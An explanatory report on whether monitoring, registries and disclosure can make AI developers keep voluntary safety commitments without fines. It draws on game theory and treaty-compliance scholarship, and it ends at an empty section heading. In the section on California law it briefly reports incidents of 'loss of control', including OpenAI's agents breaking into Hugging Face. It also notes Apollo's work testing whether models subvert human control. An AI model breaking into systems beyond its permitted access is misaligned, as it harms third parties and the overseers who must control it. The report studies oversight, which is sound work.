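# Whether monitoring and information-sharing deter defection from voluntary AI safety commitments without financial penalties

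## What have AI developers promised, and who checks?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish the test results and, in the extreme case, stop work on a model they cannot make safe. These promises are voluntary commitments, which means that no law required developers to make them. They impose no fine on a developer that breaks them. Governments, researchers and campaign groups have tried to make up for this by keeping lists of who promised what and grading what the companies publish. In November 2026, four outside groups also reached agreements to work inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

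### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to a list of commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated with them. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024, which makes sixteen. The list, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. The companies undertook:

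1. to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming");
2. to work toward sharing information about risks with governments and with one another;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to mark AI-generated sound and images so that users can recognise them;
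6. to publish a report on abilities, limits and safety tests with each significant new model;
7. to give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These promises differ widely in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but nobody outside the company can see how well it guards the model's weights. It is also hard to say what would count as breaking a promise to "work toward" something. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the text doesn't specify when a company has done enough, so they had to split the eight promises into thirty yes-or-no questions before they could score any company.

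The July text was also narrow in scope. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4. A developer that trailed the leaders could release model after model without having to report on any of them. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the point of comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

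Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their 2023 commitments to the White House. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023), published on the day of the announcement, reported that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues called the lack of a monitoring mechanism a key design flaw.

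### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks

The strongest promise came on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House list. The others included Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Elon Musk's xAI. By February 2025 four more had joined, which MLex (2025) named as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

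Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The company names thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, such as the point where a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. It tests its models to see how close they have come to those thresholds. It also describes the safeguards that would keep the risk below them, and what it will do if the safeguards fall short. In the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

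The rule is strict, but each company decides when it applies. The company sets the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk falls below it. Signatories promised to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They promised only to explain how, "if at all", external actors take part in checks. A company may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

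METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere, a Seoul signatory, had neither. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot make it safe, while xAI described thresholds that it "may utilize". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rated twelve companies, concluded that commitments this vague make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

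Developers have since added to these pledges. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed what the Government of the Netherlands (2026) published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*. The developers among them promised to disclose known risks, to build in ways of shutting their models down and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support independent evaluation. The Dutch page lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted ten, the tenth being Sakana AI. Stanciuc also noted that Google and Meta had not signed and that the signatories had agreed no shared limits on risk. A few weeks later, Google signed up to the ten Dumfries House Principles, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from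 major frontier model developers*, it is unclear whether those principles are binding.

### What "without financial penalties" leaves in play

A financial penalty here means a fine or payment that the commitment scheme or a regulator imposes for a breach. None of the promises above provides for one. Lost customers, departing staff and nervous investors do not count as financial penalties, even though they may cost a company far more than a fine would. Monitoring could work only through reactions like these. A monitor with no power to punish can still inform the developer's audience, meaning the customers, investors, employees, rivals and lawmakers who can hurt the developer once they know of a breach.

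The audience for these promises includes lawmakers, who can turn them into legal duties. The Biden administration presented the 2023 commitments as a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

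California has since enacted some of that law. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so what began as a voluntary promise can now be legally binding. In November 2026 the state also sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, on some 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control". In the best known, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A developer that keeps a penalty-free promise may now be motivated as easily by fear of legal action as by concern for its reputation, and outside observers can't tell which.

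### Who does the checking

A monitor is anyone who checks conduct against a commitment and reports the result, whether a government, a peer company, an auditor or a campaign group. Monitors and the people they inform rely on three arrangements that are easy to confuse.

A registry is a shared record in which parties enter their commitments, actions or incidents in a comparable form. The Paris signatories agreed to create a public one for the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, in a standardised format. METR already maintains a similar web page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but fills it in itself from public documents. The page links to every published framework and names the Seoul signatories that have published none.

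A disclosure requirement is a duty to publish specified information, whether or not anyone asks for it. The duty can come from law or from a company's own promise. In the sixth White House commitment, for example, companies promised to publish a report for each significant new model.

In third-party monitoring, someone other than the developer examines its conduct and reports on it. Most monitors of AI developers have had only the companies' publications to work from. Those who did get access to a model often received the finished version shortly before its release, as Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argued that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and proposed putting evaluators inside the company.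 Under its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo people are to work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, also have agreements.

The table lists these insiders alongside the main outside monitors, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies with the help of an independent review panel.

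| Monitor | Who runs it | What it looks at | Inside access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House scorecard | Wang and colleagues, university researchers | Company publications, against the eight 2023 commitments | No |
| Index of safety frameworks | METR, nonprofit | Which Seoul signatories have published a framework | No |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, nonprofit | Companies' safety practices | No |
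| Apollo pilot at OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Yes, within agreed limits |
| METR assessments at OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Yes, within agreed limits |
| Transluce pilot at OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Yes, within agreed limits |
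| Goodfire work at OpenAI | Goodfire, company | Models' internal workings during training | Yes, on terms not spelled out |

Inside access has limits. OpenAI, for example, selects the employees to whom Apollo may speak, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The monitors in the table that compare conduct with promises have no inside access. The groups that do have it mostly study models and safeguards, and although they may well find a broken promise along the way, none of them is there to check each of OpenAI's promises. The White House Accord of September 2026 includes compliance reviews of that kind. Its signatories aim to have a committee of each company's own board conduct one by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

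### Breaking a promise and taking it back

A developer defects when it fails to do what a commitment says while the commitment still stands. Suppose a developer called Alder promises in January to give an outside laboratory thirty days with every new model before release. Alder defects if it releases a model in June after giving the laboratory only ten days, while the promise is still on its website.

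Now suppose that in May Alder changes "thirty days" on the page to "an appropriate period", then releases the same model after the same ten days. It has broken no commitment, but the public gets the same model with the same testing. This is retreat, the weakening or withdrawal of a commitment, usually before it would have constrained the developer. A monitor who compares Alder's conduct with its current text will report a breach in the first case but not in the second, and only someone who kept the January version will notice the change. The Seoul text makes retreat possible because it lets signatories change their approach if they explain why. All twelve frameworks METR examined have a procedure for updates.

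Real cases are harder to judge than Alder's. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". The November agreements give them much less access, and OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord but plainly do not satisfy Altman's pledge, and suspects that OpenAI is walking the pledge back. OpenAI's answer, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), was that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI has either defected from the September pledge or kept only part of it, unless it now considers itself bound only by the Accord, in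 which case it has retreated from the pledge without announcing it.

### Keeping a promise and keeping it because someone is watching

The rate at which developers comply does not show how much of that compliance monitoring caused. Alder might give the laboratory its thirty days because a faulty model would lose it customers. The laboratory would then correctly report that Alder kept its word, even though the prospect of that report had not influenced Alder. A rival might skip the testing even though a campaign group was watching and would publish the fact the next morning, in which case monitoring would have failed to deter it.

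Compliance can look like a result of monitoring when it isn't, for two reasons. One is the shallow commitment, a promise to do what the party would have done anyway. When OpenAI agreed at Seoul to publish a safety framework, it already met that commitment because it had adopted one the year before, as its vice-president of global affairs noted in the UK government's press release. The other is the selection effect, in which the parties that sign are the ones already willing to comply. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories of the White House commitments tended to score higher than later ones, as one would expect if the keenest companies signed first. Longer exposure to scrutiny could also explain the difference.

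Even the level of compliance is hard for outsiders to measure. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit only when they found a public document showing that it had acted. But the companies had promised to publish such evidence only under the sixth commitment, and a company that protects its model weights very well has good reason to keep the details secret. So the scores may be too low. They may also be too high, because the researchers relied entirely on what the companies chose to disclose about themselves.

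Nvidia's case shows that the order of events reveals little about why a developer published a framework. Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments late, and one version of METR's index lists it among seven signatories with no published framework. By December 2025, METR was counting Nvidia's framework among the twelve. The company may have published because the list embarrassed it, because its lawyers were considering California law, or because it had finished a document it had always meant to write. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing similar developers with and without a monitor, or comparing one developer's conduct before and after monitoring began, with the law unchanged in between.

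## How can being watched change behaviour when nobody is fined?

Monitoring can make a party keep a promise by exposing it to a loss other than a fine, such as losing customers or partners. It can also work without any threat, by removing a reason to break the promise. Most of the theory comes from the study of countries and merchants, because no world government enforces treaties and medieval merchants often traded where no court could enforce their agreements.

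### What exposure has to cost

Take Alder again, the invented developer that promised an outside laboratory thirty days with every new model. Suppose that an early release would earn it an extra $10 million, and that a scandal would cost it $50 million in lost customers and staff. The scandal may never happen. Somebody has to discover the early release, and then customers or staff have to care enough to leave. Alder will keep its promise if

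q × a × L ≥ g

where

- q is the chance that a monitor detects the breach and reports it;
- a is the chance that an audience acts on the report;
- L is what Alder loses if the audience acts;
- g is what Alder gains by breaking the promise.

The left side is Alder's expected loss from defecting. Suppose the gain g is 10, the loss L is 50, and the audience acts on one reported breach in ten (a = 0.1). Even with a perfect monitor (q = 1), the expected loss is only 5, half the gain. Alder therefore releases early, and although the monitor reports it accurately, the audience usually does nothing. If the audience instead acts three times in ten, a monitor that catches nine breaches in ten produces an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.3 × 50 = 13.5. Alder then waits, because the expected loss exceeds the gain.

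Because the three terms are multiplied, a low value for one limits the effect of raising the others. If a is 0.1, no improvement in monitoring can deter Alder unless the scandal would cost it at least $100 million. If a is 0.3, a monitor that catches two breaches in three is enough to deter it. Spending money on better detection is therefore wasteful if the audience will not react. Monitors can sometimes raise a as well as q, because a customer who would never read twelve safety frameworks might act on one table that compares them.

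Deterrence depends on Alder's own estimates of q and a, so even a good monitor has no effect if nobody at Alder has heard of it. The inequality also treats a company as a single decision-maker that calculates without emotion. It takes L as given, although an audience usually has to give something up to impose a loss, as when a customer who drops Alder loses a model it liked.

### When the parties will meet again

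Repeated dealing is one source of L. Suppose that Alder and a rival, Birch, promise each other to test every new model for thirty days, and that each decides afresh at every release whether to do it. Game theorists call a single round of this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company's payoff in a round takes one of four values:

- T, the temptation, if it skips the tests while the other company tests;
- R, the reward, if both test;
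- P, the punishment, if neither tests;
- S, the sucker's payoff, if it tests while the other skips.

A company does best when it skips testing and the other company tests (T), next best when both test (R), worse when both skip (P), and worst when it tests and the other skips (S). In a single round, each company does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and end up worse off than if both had tested.

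In the repeated version, each company gives the next round a weight of δ (delta), between 0 and 1, compared with this one. This weight can be read as the chance of there being a next round. Both companies test until a monitor reports a breach, and after that neither ever tests again. The monitor catches a breach with probability q, and undetected breaches go unpunished.

A company that keeps its promise receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A company that cheats once receives T now. With probability q it then receives P in every later round, and with probability 1−q the monitor misses the breach and the company goes back to receiving R. Keeping the promise pays if

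R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δ[qP + (1−q)R]/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T−R) / ((T−R) + q(R−P))

Checking a single act of cheating is enough, because if one act does not benefit a company, a longer pattern of cheating will not either. In the table, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1. The last column shows δ, the chance of another round, converted into the number of further rounds that the companies must expect.

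| Chance of detection (q) | Lowest δ at which the promise holds | Further rounds expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 |

Two companies that expect to compete for years can therefore sustain a promise even if they monitor each other poorly. Deterring a company that expects to win the race outright next year takes very good monitoring, and it may defect even then.

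This is the first inequality in another form. The gain g is T−R, the loss L is the discounted total of lost rewards, δ(R−P)/(1−δ), and a is 1 because Birch always retaliates. Nobody pays a fine, but the cheat gets 2 less in every later round because cooperation has ended.

In *After Hegemony*, a study of how countries cooperate without a dominant power, Keohane argues that cooperation can last among a small number of governments that deal with one another constantly and watch one another closely. A government that finds its partners reneging can stop cooperating too, and that prospect reduces the temptation to renege. The companies building the most capable AI models roughly fit the first part of this description, since there are only a handful of them. Watching one another closely is harder for them because they cannot see into their rivals' laboratories.

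### Reputation

A party that breaks a promise can also lose the trust of people who were never involved in it. Borrowing from the economist George Akerlof, Keohane compares governments to used-car sellers. A buyer who can't tell a sound car from a bad one will offer less for both, so the owner of a sound car may refuse to sell, and a trade that would have suited both sides falls through. A dealer with a good reputation avoids this problem. Similarly, a government known for keeping its word can more easily persuade others to make agreements with it, so its reputation is an asset it can lose.

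A government may obey a rule that hurts it on one issue because breaking the rule would make its partners trust it less, which would bring losses on other issues. Keohane thinks that international institutions strengthen this effect because they supply standards for measuring conduct and forums in which governments can judge one another. The Seoul commitments are weak as a standard because they contain no common thresholds.

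The law professor Andrew Guzman based a theory of international law on reputation. As Brewster summarises it in an article on the limits of such arguments, only states with good reputations enjoy the benefits of cooperation, and a state that puts a promise into law offers its reputation as collateral. A public safety commitment might work the same way for a developer that wants contracts with governments or cautious companies.

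A developer's reputation can serve as collateral only if the people watching will deal with the developer again and learn something from the breach that matters to those dealings. A bank that buys an AI model to sort its correspondence may care a good deal about leaks of customer data and very little about a skipped test for biological weapons risks. A developer could therefore lose its reputation for safety while keeping its reputation for reliable products.

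### A record that strangers can consult

In a small trading community, everyone soon hears who cheated. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked what could keep traders honest once they were too many and too scattered for word to spread this way. The fairs of Champagne, the centre of European commerce in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries, inspired their work.

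In their model, two traders meet only once, and each either deals honestly or cheats. If both deal honestly, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α (alpha), which is more than 1, while the partner takes a loss. If both cheat, which amounts to not trading, both get 0.

Traders can remain honest if they trade often enough and each knows how a new partner behaved last time. If a trader cheats, his next partner punishes him, even though the cheating did that partner no harm. When traders know nothing about a new partner's past, cheating has no later consequences, so everyone cheats every time.

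Milgrom and colleagues then add a record-keeper, the "law merchant", and each deal runs as follows:

1. Each trader may pay a fee, Q, to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments on record.
2. The two trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A victim who asked beforehand may complain, at a cost of C.
4. The law merchant, who in the basic model never errs, awards the victim damages of J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him to pay.
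6. A refusal goes on the permanent record, and traders who see it there will not deal with him.

Honesty survives if

(1−Q)δ/(1−δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α−1 and f(C)

Here f(J) is what it costs the cheat to pay J, including any value lost in the transfer, and f(C) is the same function applied to C. The expression on the left is the value of all future honest trade, which the cheat forfeits if he refuses to pay. Paying must cost him less than that, or he will accept exile. Paying must also cost him at least as much as the extra profit from cheating, and the award must be large enough to make complaining worthwhile.

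The conditions are less demanding than they look. In the harshest example that Milgrom and colleagues give, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, each enquiry costs a third of an honest profit, a complaint costs three honest profits, and half of any payment is lost on the way. Measured in honest profits, future trade is worth two-thirds of 9, or 6, when δ is 0.9. The damages also cost the cheat 6, which cancels his extra gain of 6 and leaves just enough incentive to be honest.

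These damages are a financial penalty, but the deterrent is exclusion from future trade. If the law merchant awarded no damages and permanently recorded every proven cheat, cheating would bring a one-time gain of α−1 and forfeit trade worth (1−Q)δ/(1−δ). Traders would still have reason to stay honest whenever the lost trade was worth at least as much as the gain. But victims would have no reason to complain, because complaining costs C and would recover nothing. A record without damages therefore needs somebody else to report cheating, and a nonprofit with its own funding, such as METR, can do that.

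It is harder to find an equivalent in AI for the traders who consult the record. A merchant who checks his partner's past helps keep everyone honest but pays for the check himself, so he would rather leave it to others. The law merchant solves this by hearing complaints only from traders who checked their partner's record before trading. METR's list of Seoul signatories without a published framework is free to read, so Q, the price of checking, is close to zero, but a customer who ignores the list loses nothing. The list deters companies only if its readers refuse to do business with those on it.

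The record-keeper may also be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues show that honest traders can refuse to pay a record-keeper who threatens to damage their reputations, since paying once would invite further demands. They found it harder to stop him from taking bribes to hide a cheat's record. Monitors who depend on an AI developer for access face a milder temptation to hide that developer's violations.

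Historians have challenged the account of the fairs behind the model. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions, rather than private judges, enforced contracts there. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a recent review, mentions research questioning whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. Milgrom and colleagues themselves describe fairs that controlled who came and went and locked up merchants caught cheating. The model still shows mathematically that a record can be enough to deter cheating if people consult it and act on it, but the fairs are poor evidence that a record alone ever did so.

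### Reassurance

Unlike the parties discussed so far, some developers may not want to cheat even if they could get away with it. Suppose Alder would gladly test for thirty days if Birch did too, and its only fear is losing customers to Birch while testing alone. Its payoff might be 4 if both test, 3 if it skips while Birch tests, 2 if neither tests and 0 if it tests alone. Let p be Alder's estimate of the chance that Birch will test. Testing is worth 4p to Alder and skipping is worth 3p + 2(1−p), so Alder tests if p is at least two-thirds.

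If Alder thinks Birch is as likely to test as not, testing is worth 2 to Alder and skipping is worth 2.5, so Alder skips. Then a monitor that Alder trusts reports that Birch has been testing all along, and Alder raises its estimate of the probability that Birch will test to 0.8. Testing is now worth 3.2 and skipping 2.8, so Alder keeps its promise although nobody has threatened it. It would have done the same if the monitor had told only Alder and published nothing.

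Keohane allows for this when he describes self-interested governments that are willing to cooperate if others do, and institutions that make a double-cross less likely. The best-known work on such cooperation outside diplomacy is *Governing the Commons*, by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites it for the finding that fairly small communities can secure compliance with their own norms without a sovereign. But neighbours can still punish one another in many small ways, so reassurance may not be the only reason they comply.

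A party that wants to be trusted has a reason to invite monitoring. Keohane quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on how the United States could convince the Soviet Union that it was not planning a surprise attack. Schelling thought the Americans would need some way to authenticate the facts, not just tell the truth. In the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, both countries promised not to obstruct each other's verification by deliberate concealment. The United States then put opaque shelters over its missile silos while working on them, as Chayes and Chayes recount, and the next treaty had to ban shelters that impeded verification.

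Reassurance can work alone only if a developer would keep its promise once it was certain that its rivals would keep theirs. In this example Alder would test, because its payoff is 4 if it tests and 3 if it skips. In the prisoner's dilemma it would skip, because its payoff is 5 if it skips and 3 if it tests, so reassurance about Birch would not be enough without a threat. Outsiders can't easily tell which situation a developer is in, because a company that intends to cheat has good reason to claim that it is only waiting for the others.

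### Breaches that nobody chose

All the calculations above treat a breach as a decision. Chayes and Chayes think it seldom is, at least among countries. They trace most apparent treaty violations to ambiguous text, a country's lack of money or skill to do what it promised, or the time needed to make the change. In this managerial view of compliance, threats are largely irrelevant, and a monitor is useful because its reports show who needs an explanation or help.

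Their clearest case is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after countries signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their annual use of these chemicals, as it required. The members set up a group of experts, which found that most of the countries in default were developing ones that could not produce the figures without technical help. A fine would have punished these countries for lacking expertise. The treaty's members and staff worked to improve reporting and had some success.

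Ambiguity is harder to fix, because it can suit the party making the commitment. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, but a treaty with the Soviet Union banned tests of "components" of such a system. A special legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each test against a detailed set of rules and concluded that the United States was complying. The rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes believe that the unit applied its rules conscientiously, but doubt that the United States would have accepted the same arrangement from the Soviet Union. A developer that decides for itself whether its model has crossed its own threshold is in much the same position as the United States was.

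Rewording a rule sometimes does more than monitoring it better. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but authorities had great difficulty verifying what a captain did in mid-ocean. Tightening the limits achieved little. In 1978 the maritime organisation required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water a ship takes on for balance. Shipping authorities could easily check for the tanks, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. In the terms of the first inequality, the new rule raised q from a low value to nearly 1, and the tanks also removed the opportunity to cheat. Among the White House commitments, the promise to publish reports is easy to check, like the tank rule, while the promise to protect model weights is hard to verify, as the discharge limits were.

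The evidence for the general claim is weaker than these cases suggest, as Chayes and Chayes admit. They describe a general tendency to comply as a background assumption, chosen for its usefulness, that nobody can verify empirically. They do cite a survey by Keohane of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which the country seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment. Critics reply that countries comply readily because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway.

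The argument is also somewhat weaker for AI pledges than for treaties. Chayes and Chayes expect compliance partly because treaties are legally binding and because officials spend years fitting them to their countries' interests. A company can sign a voluntary pledge with far less preparation and is not legally bound by it. Large developers also have plenty of money and engineers, though they may all lack a method, since a company can sincerely promise a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build. Needing more time is a plausible excuse in some cases, perhaps including Nvidia's late framework.

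### Where a penalty hides

Chayes and Chayes call the usual way of dealing with a suspected violator "jawboning". The other parties ask for its reasons, examine them, and help with any real difficulty. Once the violator runs out of excuses, it has to either comply or openly flout its obligation, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. In several of the examples Chayes and Chayes give, though, more than persuasion was at stake.

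One example is the radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty on missile defence required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, but this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviets said for years that it tracked objects in space, but they eventually admitted the breach and agreed to get rid of the radar. Repeated argument may have led them to give in, but the United States had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the dispute.

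The 1989 ivory ban is an even clearer example. The treaty on endangered species let any member opt out of the ban, so Japan, a major buyer, could have stayed out without breaking a rule. It joined, and the head of its Environment Agency said that Japan wanted "to avoid isolation in the international community". No one proposed a fine, but Chayes and Chayes add that the United States had hinted at trade sanctions and that the other members had threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Since opting out was lawful, the case suggests that observers can deter members from leaving a commitment as well as from breaking it, if they care enough about the outcome.

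| Mechanism | What the monitor supplies | Why the party complies | Non-financial penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | News of a breach | Partners would stop cooperating | Yes |
| Reputation | Evidence of past conduct | Others would trust it less in future deals | Yes |
| Central record | One place to look up cheats | Strangers would refuse to deal | Yes, and the original model adds damages |
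| Reassurance | Evidence that others comply | It no longer fears complying alone | None, if it prefers that everyone comply |
| Management | Early notice of difficulties | It gets an explanation, help or time | None for honest failures, often one for wilful breaches |

Each mechanism should produce a different pattern of compliance. If developers comply because they fear losing customers or staff, publicity should have the most effect where customers and staff can easily leave, and confidential reports should have little. If they comply because they are reassured that rivals are complying too, their conduct should improve after rivals exchange reports in private. On the managerial view, breaches should be most common where clauses are vague or signatories are inexperienced, and should become rarer once someone clarifies the wording or offers help, whether or not the breaches are made public.

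## When does theory say monitoring fails or makes things worse?

Countries keep most of their treaty promises, although hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one. Chayes and Chayes concluded from this that threats of punishment matter little. Their critics agree that compliance is high but reject that conclusion, because a government can keep every promise if it promises very little.

### Easy promises

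Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary school-board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

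Governments choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their music. The argument has five steps:

1. Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect members to keep breaking, so most existing treaties are fairly easy to keep.
2. High compliance with these treaties therefore does not reveal whether governments would keep harder promises without enforcement.
3. To find out, researchers have to look at a treaty's "depth of cooperation", which is how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it.
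4. Where each side can gain by cheating, a deeper treaty raises the gain from cheating faster than it raises the gain from cooperating.
5. Deeper treaties therefore need stronger punishment. Without it, governments will break them or, more often, never sign them.

The fourth step comes from a model in which two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. If one cheats, both return to high tariffs for a set number of periods. Each country values the next period at 95 per cent of the present one. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even endless punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs Downs and colleagues chose, but the model shows that a promise can be too ambitious for the available punishment to sustain, even if everyone can see who is cheating.

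In this model, a country that cheats pays no fine but loses the other country's tariff cut, a kind of loss that can also arise from a voluntary commitment. Downs and colleagues therefore argue against monitoring with no consequences, but their argument allows for monitoring that leads to consequences other than fines. They make the same point about the rule that oil tankers must carry separate ballast tanks, which Ronald Mitchell, another scholar of the managerial school, had described. The tanks were easy to check, but ports could also detain a tanker without the right certificate, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines.

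Several treaties fit the argument. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. SALT II let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, much as they had already planned. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and the great powers broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the limit of 33,000 tons by almost 3,000 tons, and Japan cheated systematically and often in secret.

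The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they were deep and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that such agreements exist, but doubt that these were as deep as they look, since the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing. Depth is hard to measure because it depends on what a government would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

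Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, draws a related distinction between compliance, where conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule changes conduct in the desired way. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked almost perfect. Evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. Chayes and Chayes note that the whale population crashed under the same quotas.

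A broken promise can do more good than a kept one. If Alder would test its models for ten days anyway, keeping a promise to test for ten days achieves nothing. If it instead promises thirty days and tests for twenty, it has defected, but the public has gained ten extra days of testing.

The AI commitments include both easy and demanding promises. Publishing a safety framework required little of OpenAI because it already had one. Halting development of a model that would otherwise make a great deal of money would be much more demanding, and a good record of publishing reports is weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to do so.

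### What the managerial school can answer

Chayes and Chayes's article partly answers this critique, though it appeared three years earlier. They see a shallow treaty as a sensible start, because members can tighten it as they gain experience. In 1985, for example, governments agreed only to cooperate on research and policy to protect the ozone layer. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they promised to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out by the same date. On this view, it is premature to judge a treaty by the depth of the first agreement.

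Downs and colleagues read the Montreal Protocol differently, citing research suggesting that polluters were ready to make its cuts voluntarily. They also point out that most of the reductions came before ratification. They think trade is a better test because its rules grew stricter over decades. When governments created the World Trade Organization to oversee more demanding rules, they also made it much harder for an offender to block retaliation. Stronger enforcement may have made the deeper promises possible, but governments may also have accepted it because they already wanted freer trade, so the order of events does not settle the dispute.

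In another work, which Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery deters a deliberate cheat "regardless of the prospect of sanctions", because discovery reduces what the cheat can expect to gain. This is plausible when the gain depends on secrecy. If Alder skips tests but tells cautious customers it ran them, exposure removes the advantage it wanted. But if it skips them to release a model before Birch does, it keeps its lead even after everyone finds out. Downs and colleagues give the example of a North Atlantic fishing agreement, where they think the benefits of cheating were too great for openness alone to offset.

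The two schools disagree less about cases where cheating gains little. Downs and colleagues accept that new technology, prices or ideas can make a demanding agreement easy to keep without much enforcement. For AI, cheaper and faster safety tests might improve compliance more than better monitoring, because they reduce the gain from skipping tests.

### Signing and then cheating

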